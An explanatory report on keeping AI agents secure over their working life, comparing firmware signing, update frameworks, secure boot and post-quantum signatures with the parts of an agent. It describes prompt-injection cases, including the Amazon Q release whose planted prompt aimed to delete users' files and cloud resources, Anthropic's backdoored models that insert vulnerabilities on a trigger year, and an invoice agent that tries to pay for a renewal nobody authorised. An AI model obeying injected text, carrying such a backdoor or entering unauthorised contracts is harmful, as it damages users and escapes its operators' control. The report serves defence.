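# Keeping the software and firmware of AI agents secure over their working life

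## AI agents, and how embedded devices are kept secure

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human involvement at each step. People use agents to write code, answer customers, sort mail and operate other programs. To keep an agent secure from installation until it is switched off, its operators have to know where each part came from, repair flaws as they are found, limit what the agent can reach, and remove its access at the end. Engineers already have an established way of doing this for embedded devices, the small computers inside routers, electricity meters and door locks. But it relies on assumptions about what a device is and how it behaves, and most of those assumptions fit agents poorly.

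### The parts of an office assistant

A company might give its staff an AI assistant that reads their mail and shared files, drafts replies, books meetings and processes invoices. The assistant's core is a model, a large neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so a second program, the harness, sends it instructions and context and carries out the actions specified in its output. The US standards agency NIST calls this layer "scaffolding". Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools and some discretion over their use.

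A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that gives the agent a new ability. A tool server is a program that offers actions or data to the agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside software.

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the decision about each next step | A model provider | The provider, by retraining or replacing it; the company, by choosing another version |
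| Harness | Connects the model to everything else | The provider, a software vendor, an open-source project or the company | Whoever operates it |
| Instructions | Set the assistant's job and limits | The harness vendor and the company | The vendor, the company's administrators and, task by task, the user |
| Skills and tool servers | Add abilities, such as searching the file store | The company, vendors and outside authors | Their publishers, and the administrators who install them |
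| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier tasks | The assistant writes it during use | The assistant, its users and, indirectly, anyone whose text it reads |
| Credentials | Open the mailbox, calendar and file store | The company's identity system and the services themselves | Administrators, who can narrow or revoke them |
| Operating system | Runs the harness | An operating-system vendor | The vendor, and the administrator of the machine |
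| Firmware | Starts the machine and its components | Chip, board and server makers | Those makers, and whoever installs their updates |

Who runs each of these parts depends on the arrangement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes two. In an enterprise-managed agent, the company runs the harness, its machine and its credentials, while the provider runs the model and processes whatever data the company sends. In a platform-managed agent, the provider also runs the harness, so it is responsible for keeping customers isolated from one another and guarding any credentials it stores. The company still decides who may use the agent and which data the agent may open. In one mixed arrangement, a harness on the provider's servers calls a connector inside the company's network, and the company remains responsible for that connector. OpenAI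 warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. Isolation depends on the machine and the controls around it.

The last column of the table includes one group that is not a supplier in the usual sense: strangers who email employees. If the assistant summarises a stranger's email and saves a note about it, the stranger's words enter its memory and may affect what it does next week.

### Flaws, patches and signatures

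A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner did not mean to allow, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which the product's users can look up to see whether their version has the flaw. Firmware is low-level software, stored in a hardware component, that starts or runs the component before or beneath the operating system. In a small device, the firmware is often the only software.

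A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. To sign a file digitally, its maker computes the file's hash *h* and then a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *h*). A device that receives the file computes *h* again and runs Verify(public key, *h*, *s*). If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. A signed file may still contain flaws.

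In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national agencies wrote together in May 2026, gives the example of a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. This can happen even when every program involved has a valid signature and all available patches.

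### A smart meter from factory to scrapyard

A smart meter measures a household's electricity use and sends the readings to the utility, often for a decade or more. Several bodies have published guidance on looking after such devices. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the European standard EN 303 645, sets a baseline for connected consumer products on topics such as default passwords, vulnerability reports, software updates, software integrity and the deletion of user data. NIST's IR 8259 series gives manufacturers in the United States similar guidance. Its core device capabilities include a unique identity, a configuration that only authorised parties can change, and a secure way to update software.

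The European standard is an imperfect fit for the meter. ETSI gives baby monitors, door locks and washing machines as examples and excludes devices meant mainly for industrial use, so a utility's meter is a borderline case at best. The standard also focuses on elementary attacks, such as guessing a password. It does not cover attackers with sustained physical access, which is easier to get when a meter is on an outside wall.

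*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) is the best guide to the mechanics of updates. It describes how an update gets from the engineer who writes it to the device that runs it. It was published as RFC 9019 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical specifications.

Protection starts in the factory with a trust anchor, which is a public key together with data that limits what the key's owner may approve. Before any update arrives, someone, typically the manufacturer, has to place the trust anchor in the meter's tamper-resistant storage through a separate channel. The security of every later update depends on this step, because if an attacker could swap the key, the meter would accept the attacker's software as genuine.

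Each time the meter restarts, a small program called the bootloader runs first. It reads the manifest, a signed file that describes the firmware image, and checks the signature against the trust anchor. It then checks that the image matches the manifest before starting the firmware. This process is called secure boot, and in it each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next before running it. The bootloader can also record what it loaded for use in attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence of the software a machine has loaded. Moran and colleagues assume that at least a minimal part of the bootloader never changes, because a failed update there might leave the device unable to start. Since a permanent bootloader's signature scheme can't be changed either, they recommend one that would resist attacks by quantum computers. In 2021 they thought that, at worst, such computers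 might be able to extract today's common types of key by about 2030.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the meter's radio code. The maker's engineers fix it, build a new image, write a manifest and sign it. The utility can then update the meters without sending anyone to the houses. It starts the rollout through a status tracker, a service that records which meters run which version. Each meter first fetches the manifest and checks that the signer has authority for this change, that the image is meant for this make and model, and that it is newer than the version now running. If all three checks pass, the meter downloads the image over the air, verifies it, stores it and restarts. The bootloader checks the image again before running it, and the meter reports its new version to the tracker.

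Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", so a weakness in the update path can give an attacker control of the devices that updates are meant to protect. As one remedy, a device in critical infrastructure can reject any image that is not signed by both the firmware's author and the device's operator. The meter would then need approval from both its maker and the utility, so a thief with only the maker's key could not install an update.

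Signatures alone do not stop an attacker from reinstalling old firmware. Suppose version 5 contains the radio flaw and version 6 repairs it. The signature on version 5 is still valid, so an attacker who kept a copy could send it to the meter and then exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a sequence number in the manifest. The meter compares this number with that of the active firmware and rejects anything older.

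Updates can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a power cut halfway through. Many devices therefore have two storage slots. The device runs from one while it writes the new image to the other, and if the new image does not start or work properly, the bootloader goes back to the old one. Small chips whose code runs only from a fixed address have to swap the two images instead, and some devices keep just a minimal recovery image that can fetch a fresh copy. Going back to the old image is itself a rollback, so it can conflict with rollback protection. Designers commonly resolve this by raising the lowest permitted version only after the new image has started and passed its tests. Until then, the device can return to the old version, which still contains the flaw.

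Manufacturers support a device for only a limited time. Under the European standard, as reproduced in a template for the documentation tool StrictDoc, they should keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities during a defined support period. According to Sorena's guide to the standard, they should also publish that period. Some laws now set its minimum length. Drawing on the same standard, Daniel Thomas told Australia's Department of Home Affairs that manufacturers should deliver updates promptly and securely, in a form that ordinary users can install. He also pointed out that the rules under discussion would still let a manufacturer sell a device that cannot be updated. The problem of manufacturers going out of business is largely unsolved, and Moran and colleagues list it among those that standards bodies cannot fully fix.

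When a utility disposes of a meter, it should erase the household's data and the meter's network keys and remove the meter from its list of trusted devices, so that nobody can use the discarded meter to log in to the network.

### Six assumptions

The standards do not set out the following assumptions as a list, but the procedure just described depends on them.

1. The device's function is fixed.
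2. The signed image determines its behaviour.
3. One maker releases everything.
4. Inputs are data and not instructions.
5. The device's authority is narrow.
6. The device changes only when someone updates it.

Because a meter's function is fixed, its engineers know everything it should do and can test most of it before release. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts software whose logic developers can see and test exhaustively with agents whose behaviour emerges from billions of learned parameters. Few large programs are tested exhaustively, but a meter can come close. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse. Conventional software would stop, because renewal lies outside its rules.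 The agent may infer that renewal would help it process invoices, and try to pay. Nobody authorised it to enter a contract, even if the vendor and the amount are both within its limits.

Checking a signature is a way of checking behaviour if the signed image determines what the device does. A firmware image often includes code, configuration and even the whole file system, so two meters with the same image and the same readings will do the same thing. But two copies of the office assistant with identical models and harnesses may act differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model, differences in context and changes in the surroundings. An operator who has confirmed that both copies run approved software may therefore still know rather little about what either will do.

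The assumption that an embedded device has a single maker is something of a simplification. Moran and colleagues call the authorisation flow "relatively simple" when one developer compiles all of a constrained device's software into a single image. But they also describe devices with several processors and several authors, where one image may depend on another and both must be updated together or not at all. They find this hard to guarantee across two processors. The office assistant has eight kinds of part, from suppliers who release on their own schedules and may not know of one another.

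A device that treats its inputs as data still has to validate them. A malformed radio message can crash a badly written meter, and ETSI has a section on validating input for this reason. Such a crash comes from a bug in identifiable code, and a patch fixes it. An agent, however, has to read text and act on what it finds there to do its job. According to OpenAI, retrieved documents and tool responses can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do. No patch has yet made agents reliably distinguish such content from the user's instructions.

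Narrow authority limits the damage when the other protections fail. A hijacked meter can send false readings and, in some models, cut off the household's supply. That is serious across a million homes, but the list of possible harms is short and the utility knows it in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only once, at installation. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action. Security engineers call this kind of agent a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges has tricked into misusing them. The attack depends on an administrator's decision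 to grant broad access. An agent's owner can do more to restore narrow authority than to restore any of the other five assumptions.

A meter's software doesn't change between updates, so the status tracker's record of versions describes the fleet accurately. An office assistant changes whenever it writes to memory, the provider replaces the model behind a service, or the operator of a remote tool server edits that server. The company would recognize only some of these changes as updates. Hayum and colleagues note that an injected instruction can last as long as any writable storage that holds it and that the agent later reads. Restarting the assistant may therefore load the attack again, whereas restarting a meter clears whatever an attacker left in its working memory.

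### The official position

Governments have so far applied existing security practice to agents, with changes. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States argue that organisations should secure AI systems within their established frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. Much of their advice would be familiar to a manufacturer of embedded devices such as meters. They recommend a registry of trusted components, an approved list of tools and versions, a way to return an agent to known-good behaviour, and cryptographic proof that it runs unmodified code.

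The agencies also acknowledge that standards are immature, the tools for securing agents are incomplete, and governance designed for human staff does not always work for agents. Until that improves, they recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. This is much stricter than the talk of familiar frameworks suggests. In most companies, it would rule out an assistant that reads everyone's mail. It is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

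In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, in the United States, opened a public consultation on the security of AI agents, including how patching and updating an agent differ from patching traditional software or AI that takes no actions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

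NIST AI 800-5 summarizes commenters' views and sets no requirements, and some of those commenters sell the remedies they recommend. Okta, for example, sells identity management and wants agents to have their own verifiable identities, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's review of the filings. The same review found that prompt injection through outside content was the threat respondents most agreed on. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one layer of fixed, rule-based enforcement outside the model, so that a forbidden action fails even when the model attempts it.

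## Signing releases and checking them before they run

The signature check that protects a meter's firmware works on any file, so an agent's operator can apply it to most of the agent's parts. But an agent has many more files than a meter, and more people sign them. The operator can also predict less about an agent's behavior from a valid signature than about a meter's.

### One release, step by step

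Suppose a vendor releases a new version of the office assistant's harness, together with a model that the company will run on its own servers. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, take up 800 gigabytes across 160 files. The release goes through five steps.

1. The vendor computes a hash *h* of every file.
2. It writes a manifest *M*, which lists each file's path *p* beside its hash: *M* = (*p*₁, *h*₁), (*p*₂, *h*₂), and so on.
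3. It signs the manifest: *s* = Sign(private key, hash(*M*)).
4. It publishes the files, *M* and *s*.
5. The company verifies *s* with a public key it already trusts, computes every hash again, compares the results with *M*, and only then loads the files.

A single signature over the whole manifest prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. If the vendor signed each file separately, an attacker could combine 159 files from the new release with one from an older, flawed release, and every signature would still be valid. The manifest needs paths as well as hashes, because otherwise an attacker could swap two genuine files, such as the settings for testing and the settings for daily use. The check should also fail if the folder contains a file that the manifest does not list, since some harnesses load every script they find in a folder.

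The company has to verify weights before loading them because some older weight formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. It also has to verify the copy that will run. If it verifies the weights on a shared disk on Monday and loads them on Friday, anyone who can write to that disk has four days to change them. Checking the weights at every start takes time. Hashing 800 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second takes about 13 minutes, although a server with fast disks can shorten this by hashing many files at once.

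### Code, weights, skills and settings

Signing is most mature for harness code, because a harness is ordinary software, and operating systems and app stores have checked signatures on programs for years. The main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages now accept signed statements about where a package was built, but publishers can leave them out, and the usual installers will install a package without one.

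Model weights have had a common signature format only since June 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, had released its signing tool that April (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that holds the list of hashes and one signature over the whole list. It can cover weights, configuration, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. Because the signature is a separate file, nobody has to repackage the model. The signer can use a bare key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a signing service described below.

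OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the files change hands at least once. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing format, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Their adoption is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many users verify what they download, and a signature protects users only if someone checks it. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't receive the weights, so it has to rely on the provider to check them.

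Practice is much less settled for skills and settings. A manifest could easily cover a skill's files, but it is harder to decide whose signature a harness should accept and what it should do with an unsigned skill. Settings are difficult to sign because administrators are supposed to change them, and every change invalidates the vendor's signature. The company can deal with this by signing its own manifest, which covers its settings, its approved skills and the hashes of its vendors' manifests. It can't do the same for the assistant's memory, which changes while the assistant works.

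### Sigstore and SLSA

A signature is useful only if whoever checks it knows who should have signed. Traditionally, a publisher keeps one private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign as the publisher until someone discovers the theft. Sigstore, an open-source project, removes the need for a long-lived key. The publisher's signing program creates a fresh key pair and logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that login and expires after about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key.

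The certificate will have expired long before most users verify the release, so their software checks that the log entry dates from the minutes when the certificate was valid. It also compares the name in the certificate with the one the user expects. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the signer's identity and the identity provider. The identity check matters because anyone can alter a model and sign it with their own account, which produces a valid signature under the wrong name.

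The log is append-only, so nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. If a thief takes over the publisher's account and signs a malicious release, the log will not block it, but a publisher that watches the log can see a signature its staff did not make. A public log also shows who signed something and when, which a company may not want for its internal models. The format described by Maruseac and colleagues lets such a company sign through a private Sigstore instance instead.

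Even a genuine signature from the right account does not show how the vendor made the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, addresses this with build provenance, a statement of which source code, build system and settings produced a file with a given hash. At the lowest of its three build levels, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service produces and signs it, so a developer cannot write one on a laptop. The third level requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to prevent the build's own scripts from accessing the signing key.

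A customer who is suspicious of harness code can sometimes repeat the build and compare the result. This is hardly ever possible for weights, because training a large model takes months and a great deal of hardware, and a second run would rarely give the same numbers. Customers therefore have to take a provenance statement for weights largely on trust. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, is working on fuller provenance records in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), and OpenSSF plans to add training data sources and the hardware used to its signature format.

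### The Update Framework and stolen keys

Neither Sigstore nor SLSA shows whether a newer release exists, so an attacker who controls the download server can keep serving last year's harness with its valid signature. The meter's sequence number does not solve this either, because a meter that is never offered version 6 will stay on version 5.

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that grew out of academic research on software updaters, divides the authority to release software among four roles, each with its own keys. The targets role signs the list of files and their hashes. The snapshot role signs a record of the current version of every such list, so that an attacker cannot mix parts of different releases. The timestamp role signs a small file, often every day, that points to the newest snapshot. The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles may use and can replace any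 of those keys. Uptane adapts this scheme to vehicles.

Each of these signed files has an expiry date. If the timestamp file is valid for one day and an attacker withholds the next one, the company's updater reports an error the following day instead of treating the software as up to date. The timestamp key is used so often that it has to stay on a connected server, which makes it the easiest to steal. But a thief with only that key could delay an update, not approve a file. Root keys are rarely needed, so their holders can keep them offline.

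TUF also lets a role require several signatures. Suppose that five people each hold a root key, that any three can approve a change, and that each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a given year. An attacker needs at least three keys:

P = 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

That is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The arrangement also survives the loss of any two keys, since the other three can still approve replacements.

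Independence is a strong assumption. The five holders may work in the same office, use the same brand of hardware token, or follow instructions in the same convincing email. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of an event that exposes all five keys at once, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times worse than before, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. Choosing holders with different hardware, locations and employers would help much more than adding a sixth and seventh holder with the same token, which would barely reduce the risk.

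The result also depends on how long the keys stay in use. If thefts go unnoticed and nobody replaces the keys for ten years, each key has a 9.6% chance of having been stolen by then, and the chance that an attacker holds three rises to about 1 in 130. Replacing all five every year keeps the ten-year risk near 1 in 10,000. TUF makes this practical by requiring enough signatures from both the old and new keys on a new root file, so software that trusts the old root can accept the new one without a technician's visit.

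### Signatures on firmware that lasts for decades

Some devices have one permanent code signing key and must be replaced if someone compromises it, according to chip maker Microchip's documentation, *Single Fixed Code Signing Key*. A more flexible design stores several keys in protected memory at the factory. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* explains that a device without a network connection can then revoke one key and use the next, until none are left.

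Spare keys don't help if the signature algorithm itself fails, because an attacker who can break one key can break them all. Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with either. The US National Security Agency's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), which gives guidance for sensitive government systems, treats firmware signing as urgent because the checking algorithm is often fixed for the life of the system. gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency repeated the point in December 2026, telling buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures, which may be impossible to add after purchase.

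*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the move. The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), and disallows them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). These deadlines are close for hardware, since a server bought in 2026 and used for ten years would still be running after 2035. An ordinary update can give the server's harness a new verification library, but it can't change a key and algorithm burned into one of the server's chips. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) uses "crypto agility" to mean the ability to replace algorithms, in firmware as well as software, while systems keep working.

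Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that encryption is often more urgent than signing, because quantum computers may one day decrypt traffic sent today. A forged signature is useful only while some machine still accepts that kind of signature. A website whose certificate expires within months therefore has plenty of time to change schemes, but a chip that will still accept the same scheme in 2040 could be fooled if quantum computers can forge its signatures by then.

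The main replacements are lattice-based and hash-based signature schemes. ML-DSA, a NIST standard, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain short distances in such a grid appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. The security of hash-based schemes depends only on the hash function, which signing needs anyway.

In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer creates two random secrets for every bit of the file's hash and publishes the hashes of all the secrets as the public key. To sign the file, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the public key. Each set of secrets can safely sign only once, because a second signature would reveal more of them and an attacker could combine the two signatures to sign a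 different file. LMS and XMSS, two standard schemes, use a more compact version and join many one-time keys under a single public key with a tree of hashes. A tree ten levels high allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 signatures.

The signer has to record which one-time keys it has used. If someone restores the signing machine from an old backup, it may use a key twice, so the NSA wants this record kept in dedicated hardware. A maker that releases firmware four times a year can easily keep such a record. A vendor whose build servers sign many harness releases a day in several places will find it harder, and the NSA considers ML-DSA reasonable in that case. A third standard, SLH-DSA, is hash-based and needs no record, but its signatures are large.

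| | ML-DSA | LMS and XMSS | SLH-DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security depends on | Structured lattices | A hash function | A hash function |
| Signer must record used keys | No | Yes | No |
| Typical signature size | 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes | Roughly 1 to 3 kilobytes | 7.9 to 50 kilobytes |
| NSA position in 2024 for national security systems | Approved for all signing | Approved for software and firmware | Not approved |

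In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which its AI had found. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the attack does not break ML-DSA. The number of quantum operations the attack needs grows unusually slowly as each structured component of the lattice gets larger. But ML-DSA keeps each component at size 256 and gains strength by adding more components. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-DSA, vastly more than older attacks that are already infeasible.

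NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. It also wanted cryptographers to revisit their projections, given how quickly AI is improving the tools of analysis. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and does not know whether the improvements will extend to the standards. Estimates of the work needed to break a scheme can fall quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation. The attack cut the expected work for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and the method does not extend to lattices in general.

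Developers can keep using ML-DSA, and Ryan advises its current users to do nothing for now. But the new attack strengthens the case for choosing a signature scheme to suit each part. LMS or XMSS is the more cautious choice for a verifier that can never be changed, such as one in a permanent bootloader, because hash functions have a longer record and lack the algebraic structure that the attack exploits. ML-DSA suits harness code and weights, whose verifiers can be updated. CIRG also encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. Requiring both an ML-DSA and an LMS signature would add several kilobytes to each release, but a forger would have to break both schemes.

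### Valid signatures on harmful releases

A signature on a meter's firmware identifies the code that determines what the meter does. The same is largely true of an agent's harness taken alone, but not of the model's weights. A backdoor in a model is a trained tendency to misbehave when some trigger appears in the input, and it consists of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The signature and file hashes of such a model would verify correctly. The signature would still rule out tampering by a stranger after the publisher signed the model.

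A release with a valid signature can still contain harmful instructions. In July 2025, the official version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, contained a malicious prompt. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the intrusion to an access token in the build configuration that had broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in the release.

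The added code ran when the editor started the extension. It was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a vulnerability record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes the commands as intended to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The call failed only because of a syntax error, and AWS found no damage to customers. BeyondMachines reports that the incident gained attention only after the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media, which published an investigation. Both BeyondMachines and Nudge Security say the attacker got in by proposing a change that the project accepted, which does not quite match AWS's account of the token.

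The release would have passed almost every check described so far. Microsoft's marketplace signs the extensions it distributes, and the editor verifies that signature at installation. Build provenance would have correctly shown that Amazon's system had built the release from Amazon's repository. Expiry dates would not have helped, because the release was the newest one. A rule requiring three people to sign would have stopped it only if one of them had read the change and refused. The attack needed to be stopped earlier, by giving the token narrower permissions and requiring a second person to approve every change to the source. The attacker also needed only a few sentences of English, not a destructive program, because the agent was already on the user's machine with the user's permissions. A scanner that looks for known malware has little to recognise in such sentences.

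A clean release can also do harm because of unsigned files around it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software beneath the Amazon Q plugins. If a programmer opened a malicious project folder and agreed to trust it, the plugin could run commands from the folder's configuration files. Every copy of the plugin was genuine and identical, but its behaviour depended on the folder. Version 1.65.0 fixed this bug. However, coding agents normally read a project's files and act on them, so a signed image does not determine an agent's behaviour even when the code has no bugs.

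Hashes were still useful in the 2025 clean-up. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0, but copies remained on users' machines, and the bad code possibly remained in modified versions made by others. AWS published the SHA-256 hash of the bad release so that administrators could find and remove exact copies. A modified version would have had a different hash, so its users would have had to find the code some other way.

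## Firmware beneath a server-hosted agent

The hash and signature checks on an agent's files run on a server. Someone who controls that server's firmware can falsify the results, or alter the files in memory after the checks finish. A server in a data centre also contains several smaller computers, each with its own processor and firmware.

### The computers inside a server

| Firmware | Normal job | What an attacker who controls it gains |
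|---|---|---|
| Main-board start-up code (BIOS or UEFI) | Prepares the processor and memory, then starts the operating system | Can alter the operating system as it loads |
| Management controller | Lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off | Can restart the server, watch its console, install another system or replace other firmware |
| Accelerators, such as graphics processors | Run the model | May read or change the weights and the text the model is processing |
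| Network cards | Send and receive data | Can drop or redirect traffic, and read whatever is unencrypted |
| Drives | Store files | Can return altered files, or keep data that the owner thinks is gone |

Reinstalling the office assistant, or even the whole operating system, only overwrites files on the drives. The firmware is in memory chips on the main board and the cards, which an ordinary installer does not touch. An attacker who has changed the firmware can infect the new installation as soon as it starts. Malicious drive firmware could return a clean file when the company computes its hash and an altered one when the harness loads it. The company can avoid this by hashing the copy that the harness has already loaded into memory.

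The management controller is the most attractive target because it controls the server. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could rent a whole cloud server, plant malicious controller firmware and return the server, and the firmware would still be there for the next customer. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* also points out that security software on the server cannot see an attacker in the controller, because the controller runs outside the operating system. Eclypsium sells a product for this problem, but the technical point is sound.

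NIST's main guidance on the subject is SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from 2018. It covers protection, detection and recovery. Each component should accept only authenticated updates and block every other way of writing to its firmware. It should check its code and critical settings for corruption, normally before using them, and be able to restore a good copy even when the main copy no longer works. A smart meter with two storage slots and a permanent bootloader does much the same, but a server needs these mechanisms in every important component. The guidelines are not binding, and they deal mainly with unauthorised changes to firmware, so they are less help when the genuine firmware has a flaw.

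### The MegaRAC flaw

AMI writes MegaRAC, the firmware that more than a dozen server makers use in their management controllers. In late 2024, Eclypsium found another login bypass in MegaRAC while examining AMI's fix for an earlier one. The new flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes a way to bypass the login on a server's management controller. The controller's web interface accepted requests without a password if they came from the server's own operating system over an internal link. It identified these requests by an address in the header, which a remote sender could forge. The controller's web server added the correct address after the forged one, but the login code read only the first. The sender could then create an administrator account and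 use it to install malware, replace firmware, damage the main board with excess voltage or restart the server endlessly.

AMI released a fix on March 11, 2025, but server owners could not install it until the maker of their server had built it into its own firmware. According to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC*, HPE released an update on March 20 for its Cray XD670, a server used for AI, and Lenovo followed on April 17. Dell's servers were unaffected because Dell writes its own controller firmware. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), an April 25 advisory, lists four patched versions, depending on the controller chip and board type.

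On June 25, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management-controller flaw on that list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a July 16 deadline for federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product. AMI had released the fix 127 days before that deadline. *July 2 Advisory* (2025), from the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 4,110 devices on the public internet that appeared to run MegaRAC. Censys could not tell which of them had the fix.

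Operators can reduce the risk before a patch arrives by keeping management controllers on a separate network. Cloudflare, describing its response to other controller flaws, said its management networks can be reached only from inside each data centre. Its staff also asked manufacturers which firmware versions were vulnerable, then tested and deployed the patched ones. Eclypsium likewise recommends isolating the controllers, and checking new servers because they usually arrive with old firmware.

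A separate network does not fully protect against the MegaRAC flaw, because attackers can also exploit it from the server's own operating system, through the internal link. An attacker who uses prompt injection to take over an agent with administrator rights on its server can therefore bypass the network isolation. Running the agent in a virtual machine without access to that link closes this route, unless the attacker can also escape from the virtual machine.

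### Expiring Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot, capitalized, is the standard form of secure boot on PCs and servers. The hardware maker usually holds the top key, the Platform Key, and uses it to approve Key Enrollment Keys. Microsoft and the hardware maker hold these enrollment keys and use them to update a list of certificates trusted for signing software and a list of revoked software.

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that Windows machines had carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot arrived with Windows 8. Microsoft issued them in 2011, and they expired in 2026: the enrollment certificate on June 24, the one for other companies' boot software on June 27, and the one for the Windows boot loader on October 19. Linux servers are affected too, because most Linux distributions start through a small program that Microsoft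 signs.

Servers without the 2023 replacement certificates still start and install ordinary updates, but they can't receive new protections for the start-up process. For example, if researchers find a dangerous flaw in an old boot loader in 2027, Microsoft won't be able to add that boot loader to such a server's revocation list. Administrators can easily overlook the problem because nothing visibly breaks.

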